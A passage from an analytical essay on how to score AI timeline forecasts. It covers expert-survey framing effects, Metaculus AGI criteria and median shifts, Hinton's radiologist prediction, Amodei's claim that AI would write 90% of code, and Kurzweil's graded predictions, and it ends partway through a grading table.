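Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But the survey asked when full automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it, though some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Others may have found it easier to imagine a machine passing a long list of tasks than machines replacing every surgeon and kindergarten teacher.

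### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

The survey also has two question formats for each outcome. Some respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, such as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. Others get fixed years and supply the probabilities, such as the chance that HLMI exists 20 years from now. Each respondent gets the same format throughout.

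People forecast later dates for human-level AI when asked how likely it is to arrive by a given year than when asked for the year by which it has a given chance of arriving. The two formats should give the same dates, because both ask for points on the same cumulative curve. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years for a single definition.

That is about as large as the biggest change in the HLMI date between consecutive editions, the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2042 date combines answers from both formats, and a survey that used only one would probably have produced a noticeably different date.

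AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept nearly all the questions the same as in earlier editions, so the trend over time is more reliable than any single date. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from the predicted date moving earlier.

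Some of the 19-year shift may come from a change in who was surveyed rather than from people changing their minds. In 2023, AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, and that edition had the largest drop. The next edition used the same six venues, and the date still moved five years earlier.

### From many answers to one date

Each respondent's answers give only a few points on a curve, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them. Gamma distributions are a flexible family of curves for waiting times that includes the constant hazard as a special case. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the median date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

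In an invented example, three researchers each assume a constant hazard for HLMI. Ana thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, Ben within 20 and Carla within 100.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 7% | 29% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 13% | 46% |
| 23 | 80% | 55% | 15% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 29% | 69% |

The pooled median is 23 years, which none of the three gave. The average of their three dates is 43 years. A pooled date can also hide large disagreements. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

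The choice of curve matters most when the median lies far beyond the years that people were asked about. Suppose a respondent gives full automation a 20% chance within 50 years. That person never stated a 50% date, so the curve has to supply one. A constant hazard puts it 155 years away:

50 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.20) = 155

If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, the same answer gives 88 years:

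50 × √[ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.20)] = 88

The survey's dates for full automation were 122 years away in 2016 and 142 years away in 2022. Dates that distant probably depend a lot on the shape of the curves.

Even the near end of the HLMI curve depends on the analysis. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, and their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gives its own estimates from the 2016 respondents.

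| Forecast of HLMI from the 2016 survey | Grace and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance | 2061 | 2058 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2032 |
| Chance by 2025 | 10% | 2% |

The medians are only three years apart, but the probabilities for 2025 differ by a factor of five. The two teams may have selected the answers differently as well as fitting different curves. Anyone scoring the 2016 survey on its first nine years has to choose between the two forecasts.

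The 2019 results also varied by group. New respondents gave a median of 2060, while people who had also taken part in 2016 gave 2076. The second group's median had been 2062 in 2016. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI. We can't tell how much of the 14-year shift came from the new wording.

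### How far the surveys can be checked

Few of the dates forecast in these surveys have passed. A survey published in 1973 found that most respondents expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years. They were right, if human-level means able to do every task. But the result gives no probabilities, and it would look equally accurate whether human-level AI came in 2030 or never.

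The earliest date in the 2016 survey's HLMI forecasts, 2025, has also passed without HLMI. A forecast of a 10% chance by 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecast of 2% gets 0.0004. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09, so the result barely favors the 2% forecast.

The survey's shorter-range questions offer a better test. In 2016 they covered 32 milestones, each requiring AI to match or beat human experts or professionals at a particular task. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them by 2026, so graders could now check those forecasts. If the forecasts proved accurate, that would show that researchers can predict progress on specific tasks. It would be weaker evidence for their HLMI date, since the 2022 tournament found no clear link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views.

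AI Impacts has done more to check who answers. It wrote to every author it could reach at the chosen venues and didn't mention risk in the invitation. In 2023, 15% replied. It also looked up details of non-respondents and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to take part as the average. This group tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

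The 2024 edition had a response rate of 10%. Its authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. These checks help establish what researchers believe but can't show whether those beliefs are accurate. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

The 2042 date was also 21 months old when it came out. A newer survey gives much earlier dates, but for an easier target. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years.

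That is more than ten years earlier than 2042, but the two results don't show how much researchers changed their minds. The Cybernews definition doesn't require machines to do every task or to cost less than people, and the sample was small.

### When did AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?

One item in the AI Impacts surveys shows that even a narrow prediction can be hard to resolve. Researchers predicted that AI would solve a math problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that AI had solved one. If the claim is right, the forecast was about 28 years too late, and the exact survey date makes little difference.

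But mathematicians still have to check the proof, which Todd thinks could take years. A careful scorer should leave the item open until they have.

The survey item doesn't specify which date would count. It could be September 2026, when OpenAI made the claim, the later date when mathematicians accept the proof, or the date the prize is awarded. The prize couldn't be awarded before late 2028, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers it, requires a published proof to stand for at least two years.

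The choice between 2026 and 2028 makes little difference to a forecast of 2054. It matters far more for the forecasters who in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of these problems that year. Their logarithmic score is 3.00 if the proof holds and September 2026 counts as the date, but 0.05 if the date of acceptance counts and falls in 2027 or later.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 raises a different issue, because Levent Alpöge presented it as joint work with Claude. If an item asks about AI solving a problem, a resolver would have to decide how much human help is allowed.

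A good rule would date the event to the first public description of a solution that experts later confirm. This avoids rewarding false claims and prevents a slow review from making a correct forecast count as wrong. Metaculus uses a similar rule for the stricter of its AGI questions.

### Metaculus's two lists of tests

The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). According to its background text, reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), the question was meant to narrow the wide range of dates from expert surveys. The stricter question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both require a single system to meet all the criteria.

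| Type of test | "Weakly general AI" | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a test such as Winogrande | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average |
| Math or code | Beat 75% of students on SAT math, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding test at the first attempt |
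| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from a kit |

In a Turing test, a judge talks with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The test is adversarial if the judge asks questions designed to expose the machine. Winogrande is a set of short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a word refers to. The easier question also requires the system to be able to explain its answers, so that developers can't meet the criteria by joining four separate programs together.

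AI systems have already passed some of these thresholds. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT math in 2023, above the question's threshold of about 600. Leading models have since averaged over 90% on MMLU. But the SAT criterion also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data, and outsiders usually can't check this because companies rarely publish that data.

Other tests have become outdated. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so Metaculus staff have had to decide what counts as an equivalent test. They looked at old transcripts, found that judges had asked Winograd-style questions, and used this to interpret the criterion. Developers also have little reason to run Winogrande or APPS on a new model when harder tests are available.

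The remaining tests are possible but unusual. Specialized game-playing programs have explored all of Montezuma's Revenge, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. No developer has publicly shown a single system that passes all the tests for either question, and companies have little commercial reason to have their best models build a toy car.

People disagree about which test in the easier question will take AI longest to pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. A trader on the betting site Manifold bet against "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system.

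A forecaster therefore has to estimate whether anyone will run the tests as well as whether AI could pass them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some system could meet all four criteria by the end of 2027, but only a 50% chance that anyone will demonstrate it if so. The probability that a demonstration settles the question is

0.95 × 0.50 = 48%

A reader who takes 48% as an estimate of what AI can do would be badly misled.

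The stricter question reduces this problem by allowing other kinds of evidence. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The resolution date is when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the decision comes later. Accepting more kinds of evidence makes a resolution more likely, but developers have an interest in the answer, and the author picks the other two voters.

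### How the medians moved

Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026. Dated copies of Metaculus pages show how the medians changed in the 14 months before that.

| Date of copy | "Weakly general AI" | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | not given |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
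| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later by 16 months. By October it had moved earlier by nearly a year, and the median for the stricter question by about two years. Anyone who quotes a Metaculus date for AGI should therefore say which question it comes from and what day it was taken.

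In the October copy, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The first date had already passed, so forecasters were giving about a 25% chance to dates in the past. Some may have thought that an existing system would later qualify and that the question would resolve to the date of its announcement. Others may not have updated old forecasts. The published median doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

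We can partly score earlier forecasts on the same question. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before and 2050 in early 2020. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026. If no system from before that date later qualifies, the 2023 forecast, which implied a 50% chance by January 2026, gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the August 2025 one gets 0.06. The later forecasters had about two more years of information, so their better score wouldn't show that they were more skilled.

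### Are strict criteria worth it?

The best argument for strict criteria is that forecasters can't agree on a score without them. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used a looser rule that required industry experts to agree it had happened. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased, and asked for a definition instead. The rule also didn't specify which experts would count or how many had to agree.

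Critics reply that a system could meet the criteria without being what people mean by AGI. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes (further trains) a language model on SAT problems, Winogrande and Montezuma's Revenge. This would produce a single system that does well on all three, but the extra training might make it worse at unrelated tasks.

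The stricter question faces the same objection. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't be general enough to count as AGI. That number means little, because the market had only about seven traders and its creator decides the outcome. The underlying worry, that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities might still pass, is more useful.

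A highly capable system can also fail the criteria. An AI system that could do every office job but had no robot body would transform the economy, yet it would fail the model-car criterion and therefore the stricter question as a whole. Another system might fail the Turing test because its developer trained it never to pretend to be human.

These are good reasons not to treat either date as a forecast of AGI in general, but the questions are still useful. A forecast about four named tests shows whether someone can predict progress on those tests. At least one question writer has called an older set of AGI criteria out of date and posted a new question with a more thorough definition. Forecasts on the two questions can't be compared directly, so replacing the old question would interrupt the forecasting record. It makes sense to keep both open and ask the same people to answer each.

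## Two short-deadline predictions with unclear outcomes: radiologists and code

Metaculus wrote its criteria before anyone made a forecast, but many famous predictions about AI had none, so people had to choose a test after the deadline. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists and Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction about code are two examples. People still disagree about how both turned out, largely because they are grading different claims.

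### What Hinton said

In 2016, Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, told a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that "people should stop training radiologists now." He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. (Deep learning is the method behind most modern AI, in which a many-layered program learns from examples.) The New Republic also quotes his qualification that "it might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

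So he allowed ten years as well as five. Data Skeptic's 2017 account of the talk included the ten years. Gans, an economist who was in the audience and has posted a video of the moment, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

Some later accounts omit the second deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a web page that grades well-known predictions about AI, quotes only the five-year deadline and sets the target date at 2021.

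Including both deadlines is fairer to Hinton, but it doesn't necessarily improve his score. Suppose he meant that AI had an 80% chance of outperforming radiologists within five years and a 97% chance within ten. If it hadn't done so by either date, his logarithmic score would be −ln 0.20 = 1.61 at five years and −ln 0.03 = 3.51 at ten, where lower is better.

### Ability, advice and jobs

Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do and gave advice based on that forecast. Other people have added a third claim, that radiologists would be obsolete, which is how the New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, remembers the prediction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes it as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists can do. Hinton didn't say either in the passage above, but he did compare radiologists to a cartoon coyote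 that has already run off the edge of a cliff, so it is easy to see where the idea came from.

His own descriptions of the prediction have changed too. AuntMinnie reports that in May 2025 he told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled predicting that in about five years "radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This version is about what hospitals do, and it is harder to fulfill than the original. A hospital might keep radiologists reading scans because the law requires a doctor to read them, even if AI read them better.

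| Claim | After five years (late 2021) | After ten years (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads scans better than radiologists | Missed, by Hinton's own account | Open until someone names the scans and the test |
| Radiologists no longer read scans | Missed | Missed |
| Stop training radiologists | Looked wrong | Looks worse, given the shortage |
| Radiologists are obsolete | Missed | Missed |

The claim about ability is the hardest to grade at ten years because "do better than radiologists" can mean several things. AI might beat radiologists at finding one disease on one kind of scan and still be worse at the rest of their reading. A fair test would choose the kinds of scan in advance, give the same scans to AI and radiologists, and compare their readings with diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. In 2025, Hinton said he expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and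 The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". Those comments describe AI as a useful assistant, but they don't establish whether AI or radiologists would do better alone.

Workforce data can't settle the question either, though they count against the claim that the profession is obsolete, since there is a shortage of radiologists. The AI Forecast Ledger cites an increase in US radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, or 17.3%. It also cites a 2025 article describing a significant shortage, and a projection that the supply will grow by another 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 without ending it. The 2014 count predates Hinton's talk by two years, and the 25.7% growth is a forecast.

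The number of radiologists could grow even if AI read every scan better than people do. Hospitals might order more scans, or radiologists might spend more time on other work. A reader commenting under *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* points out that radiologists also carry out procedures guided by imaging, which are much harder to automate. The Ledger describes Hinton's claim as AI outperforming radiologists, but its rule tests whether AI displaced them. Two AI models independently checked the Ledger's verdict and agreed with it, but this doesn't solve the problem, since a checker can correctly apply a rule that tests the wrong claim.

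Hinton's advice has to be judged over a longer period than his forecast. The New Republic's writer, a third-year college student in 2016, was still in the second year of residency when the article came out. Students who took the advice would therefore have been missing from the workforce in the mid-2020s and for decades afterwards. For the advice to be good, AI would have had to reduce the need for radiologists by then, not just read scans better than they did in 2021. Training too few radiologists was also riskier than training too many, because a shortage takes about a decade to fix.

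### What Amodei said

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his prediction on 10 March 2025, when asked about jobs (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

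That puts the first deadline between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026. He didn't define "the code", but he said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually but gave no date.

He gave no probability for either claim. Earlier in the talk he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, but a scorer can't apply that figure to code.

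The press soon made the prediction stronger. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption in the article said that it would write all code within a year. Amodei had said "may" about the second claim. If "may" means 40% and the prediction fails, the Brier score is 0.16. If a scorer treats it as a firm prediction at 90%, the score is 0.81.

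Amodei has returned to the 90% claim several times. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, collects his first two statements.

- In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code.
- The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".
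- In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", as Patel's transcript records, and called it "a very weak criterion".

In the Patel interview, Amodei complained that people had taken his prediction to be about jobs. He described a series of steps that he considers very different from each other. AI first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that. He estimated that the overall speedup from coding models was just 15–20% at the time. Others graded both his and Hinton's predictions by what happened to jobs, although Hinton's was about AI's ability and Amodei's was about how much people use AI.

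In January 2026 Amodei added to his series of predictions, saying that AI might do most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2026). Like Musk's renewed deadlines, this prediction needs its own score and doesn't replace the old one.

### Ninety percent of which code?

AI's share of the code depends on the total amount written as well as the amount AI writes, and AI changes that total. In this invented example, two teams each used to write 1,000 lines of code a week by hand.

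| Lines per week | Before AI | Team A, with AI | Team B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Written by AI | 0 | 900 | 9,000 |
| AI's share | 0% | 90% | 90% |

AI's share of code can rise because AI replaces code people would have written, or because people write as much as before and AI adds tests, charts and small tools that nobody would have written otherwise. As one commenter wrote on the LessWrong copy of Redwood's post, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, "The denominator isn't fixed." Another comment quotes an Anthropic staff survey in which 27% of the work people did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

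Anthropic's published figures have the same problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged (accepted into the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. The rest would be up to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much code per day as a typical engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. People may not be writing more code than before, since Anthropic says the rest includes automatically generated code. But we can't tell from the 80% figure alone how much human writing AI has replaced.

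The length of the code matters too. METR (2026) raises the possibility that AI uses more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job. If it uses exactly twice as many, AI needs to do only 82% of the work to write 90% of the lines:

(2 × 0.82) / (2 × 0.82 + 0.18) = 0.90

Scorers also have to decide whether to count all the code that AI generates, only what people merge, or only what they leave unedited. Anthropic's 80% counts lines merged into production. According to a footnote, its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. That is probably why its finance chief said "90%-plus" at around the same time, as reported in Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Google counts new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in Hindustan Times' *75% of all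 new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*. Engineers may change code before approving it, so Google's count isn't limited to unedited lines.

Figures for larger groups of programmers are less direct. Reock (2026), in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, asked developers at more than 500 organizations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. His company, DX, repeated the survey in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), which defines AI-authored code as code that needed no major human rewrites. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 widely used open-source projects for changes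 whose authors credited AI. The resulting count is a minimum, because many people don't mention that they used AI.

The latest Anthropic figure comes from an amended filing for a share offering, as reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the figure needs checking against the filing.

| Reading | Around September 2025 | Around March 2026 | Latest figure | Source |
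|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code worldwide | no measurement | no measurement | no measurement | none |
| Pull requests started by agents on GitHub | not given | 17% | over 40% (September 2026) | GitHub's own data, from Rojas |
| Merged code at hundreds of companies | 22% (fourth quarter) | 27.4% (first quarter) | see next row | developers' estimates, from Reock |
| Code without major human rewrites at over 400 companies | not given | not given | 51.9% (second quarter of 2026) | developers' estimates, from DX |
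| New code at Google | 50% (fall) | 75% (April) | 75% (April 2026) | self-reported |
| Merged code at Anthropic | about 50% (October) | not given | over 80% (May 2026), over 90% (September 2026) | estimate by Redwood Research, then self-reported |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | probably closer to 90% than 50% (October) | not given | 90% or more (mid-2026) | estimate by Redwood Research, then self-reported |
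| Open-source changes that credit AI | 0.5% (August) | not given | 5.3% (July 2026) | count by Nesbitt |

Most of these figures were far below 90% in September 2025. The exception is the broadest count at Anthropic, which includes single-use scripts. Redwood thinks that share may have been close to 90%, but says it is hard to measure and doubts that most listeners had it in mind. For merged code at Anthropic, the prediction seems to have come true between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei made it. This assumes that the May and September figures count the same thing, but they may not, because the filing refers to "contributions" to the codebase.

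The claim about AI writing "essentially all" code by March 2026 was true for some individuals. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said in January that Claude had written all 49 pull requests he had submitted in two days. None of the company-wide figures had reached "essentially all" by then.

As of October 2026, nobody had measured AI's share of code across the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The partial measurements differ by as much as AI's share grows in a year or more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US developers on GitHub. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* dates this estimate to the end of 2024. Reock's survey found only 22% a year later, while developers surveyed by the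 software company Sonar estimated 42% for 2025, including code that AI had "significantly assisted".

A scorer following one company may also lose the data if the company changes what it measures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026. But *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Pichai said the percentage was no longer a relevant measure and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

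### The published verdicts

Published verdicts on the 90% claim range from complete failure to success, and much of the difference comes from which code each grader counted.

| Grader | Date | Code counted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism | September 2025 and April 2026 | All code | Failed |
| Redwood Research | October 2025 | Merged code at Anthropic | Probably false |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | Code at Anthropic and many of its users | Came true |
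| Daring Fireball | March 2026 | All code written that day | May well be true |
| AI Forecast Ledger | 2026 | "Code", with no company named, by 2025 | Missed |

Futurism's September article, *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, said there was "essentially zero chance" that AI was writing 90% of code. It admitted that the share was hard to measure, and relied on research showing that AI slowed engineers down. But that research is about productivity, and AI could write 90% of a program and still slow the work down if people spent long enough checking the code. In April, Futurism (2026) said the prediction had "failed utterly", again citing the research on slowdowns.

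Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) also considered all code, but said AI might already be writing more than 90% of it. John Gruber, who writes the blog, had saved the prediction a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. He concluded that people might be writing about as many lines as before while AI added ten times as many, as on Team B. Nobody has measured AI's share of all code, so his verdict and Futurism's are both guesses.

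Redwood's verdict is the most useful of these because it chose a reading, explained it and estimated the share. The post calls the choice of Anthropic's own code charitable and says the prediction looks substantially worse if it covers all professional software engineering. It also estimates how much the miss should count. If the middle of Amodei's range was 4.5 months, he might have given about a 65% chance of success within six months. The post's author guesses that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by slightly more than one bit. A bit is a factor of two, so the result favors him by slightly more than 2 to 1. A rival who gave 25% would have done about that well:

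(1 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.75 / 0.35 = 2.1

That is a modest amount of evidence from one prediction, and a long way from "failed utterly".

### Missed, or right but late?

Redwood expected the 90% level to be reached 9 to 15 months after the prediction. If the merged-code figures are comparable, it took 14 to 18 months, which is at the upper end of the range in Todd's rule that "six months" from a company leader means six to 18. Whether this is a miss or a late success depends on how much extra time we allow.

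Fye and colleagues' study of technology forecasts allowed an error of up to 30% of the original horizon. The next table applies that rule, and two more generous ones, to Amodei's six-month prediction and Hinton's five-year prediction.

| Time allowed | Amodei's deadline | Merged code at Anthropic | Hinton's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original horizon | September 2025 | Missed | Late 2021 |
| 30% longer | November 2025 | Probably missed | Spring 2023 |
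| Twice as long | March 2026 | Probably missed | Late 2026 |
| Three times as long | September 2026 | Probably met | Late 2031 |

A grader who decides how much delay to allow after seeing the result can therefore produce either verdict. If any delay is allowed, this kind of prediction can hardly fail, because AI's share of code has been rising and would probably have passed 90% somewhere eventually. The fairest approach is to resolve the prediction at its stated deadline and report the delay separately. Under the merged-code reading, Amodei's first prediction missed, and the event came about 8 to 12 months after the latest deadline he gave.

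The delay is still worth recording because "missed" doesn't show how far off the date was. If a rival had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's merged code in exactly three years, that date would have been 18 to 22 months too late, while Amodei's six months was 8 to 12 months too early. Amodei missed his deadline but judged the pace better than the rival. By contrast, someone who said "within three years" would get a hit without having to be precise. In *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs reports that Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, made this kind of prediction at around the same time, saying that AI would generate 95% of code within five years. His prediction would come true whether this happened in 2027 or 2030.

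Hinton has also described his error as one of timing. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes a talk in which he said he had underestimated the time needed to largely replace radiologists by about a factor of three. That would extend his deadline from five years to 15, or late 2031. The ratio is about the same as for merged code at Anthropic, but AI hasn't largely replaced radiologists. His factor of three is therefore a new forecast, and we can't use it to give the old one partial credit. We also can't give partial credit for the direction, because nobody can confirm it was right until AI replaces most radiologists or people give up on the idea.

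Errors with equal ratios can also have very different consequences. A company that prepared for AI-written code a year early may have wasted some money. A hospital system that stopped training radiologists ten years too early would have had far too few of them. The delay in years therefore matters more to people deciding whether to rely on a forecast, while the ratio is more useful for comparing forecasters who work at different horizons.

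### Whose figures to trust

Futurism argues that technology executives have a financial reason to exaggerate what AI will soon do. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it makes sense to be careful with Amodei's claims, but this incentive doesn't show that his prediction failed.

The incentive matters more when the forecaster also supplies the evidence. Redwood's post points out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. It advises against relying on his offhand remarks and puts more trust in specific figures from Anthropic's official technical documents. The later record supports this advice. Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" in October 2025, but the figure Anthropic published for merged code in May 2026 was still only "more than 80%". A share-offering filing should be even more reliable, because a company can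 face legal penalties for false statements in one.

Employees have incentives too. Jacobs reports that Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, and that Meta set targets for how much of some engineers' code AI should write. DX warns that developers may overstate their AI use if they think it affects how their employer judges them. It adds that developers may undercount code from agents that work on their own, so their reports could be too high or too low.

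Graders have an interest in finding dramatic failures, which make better headlines than ambiguous results. The AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, so its predictions will tend to be bold. Only one of the five it has settled came true, but that is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. Graders can reduce the influence of their own interests by choosing how to read a prediction before looking at the figures, or by weighting several readings in advance.

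Harsh grading can also discourage useful forecasts. Redwood's post raises the concern that it would give company leaders a reason to stop making specific predictions, and promises to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones. Amodei gave a percentage and a deadline, which many executives don't do, and these let Redwood estimate how wrong he was.

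## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, graded by himself and by volunteers

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early reading machines and speech recognition systems, made hundreds of predictions that graders could read in several ways, while Hinton and Amodei each made only a few. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, so we can compare one author's loosely worded predictions at horizons of about 10 and 20 years.

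### Kurzweil's own grades

In October 2010 Kurzweil published a long self-assessment, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which divides his predictions for 2009 into 147 items.

| Kurzweil's grade | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

He adds the first two rows to get 127 out of 147, or 86%. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprints a later reply explaining that "essentially correct" means a prediction came true in 2010 or 2011. He allowed the extra time because he had made his predictions for whole decades. But he did the grading in October 2010, when some of those events had not yet happened, so part of it was a forecast.

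Kurzweil had scored the same book differently nine months earlier, in January 2010. He counted 108 predictions and graded 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critique in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie. By October, Kurzweil had divided the text into more items and graded 17 as partially correct, up from three.

### The volunteers' grades

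Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted a more independent result. He graded ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers through the forum LessWrong and Reddit's futurology section, as he explains in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Volunteers graded each one as true (1), weakly true (2), cannot decide (3), weakly false (4) or false (5). Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could grade only the most embarrassing ones. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

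| | 2009 predictions | 2019 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Volunteers who returned grades | 9 of 18 | 34 of 46 |
| Grades given | 531 | 3,078 |
| Average number of grades per statement | 3 | 29 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
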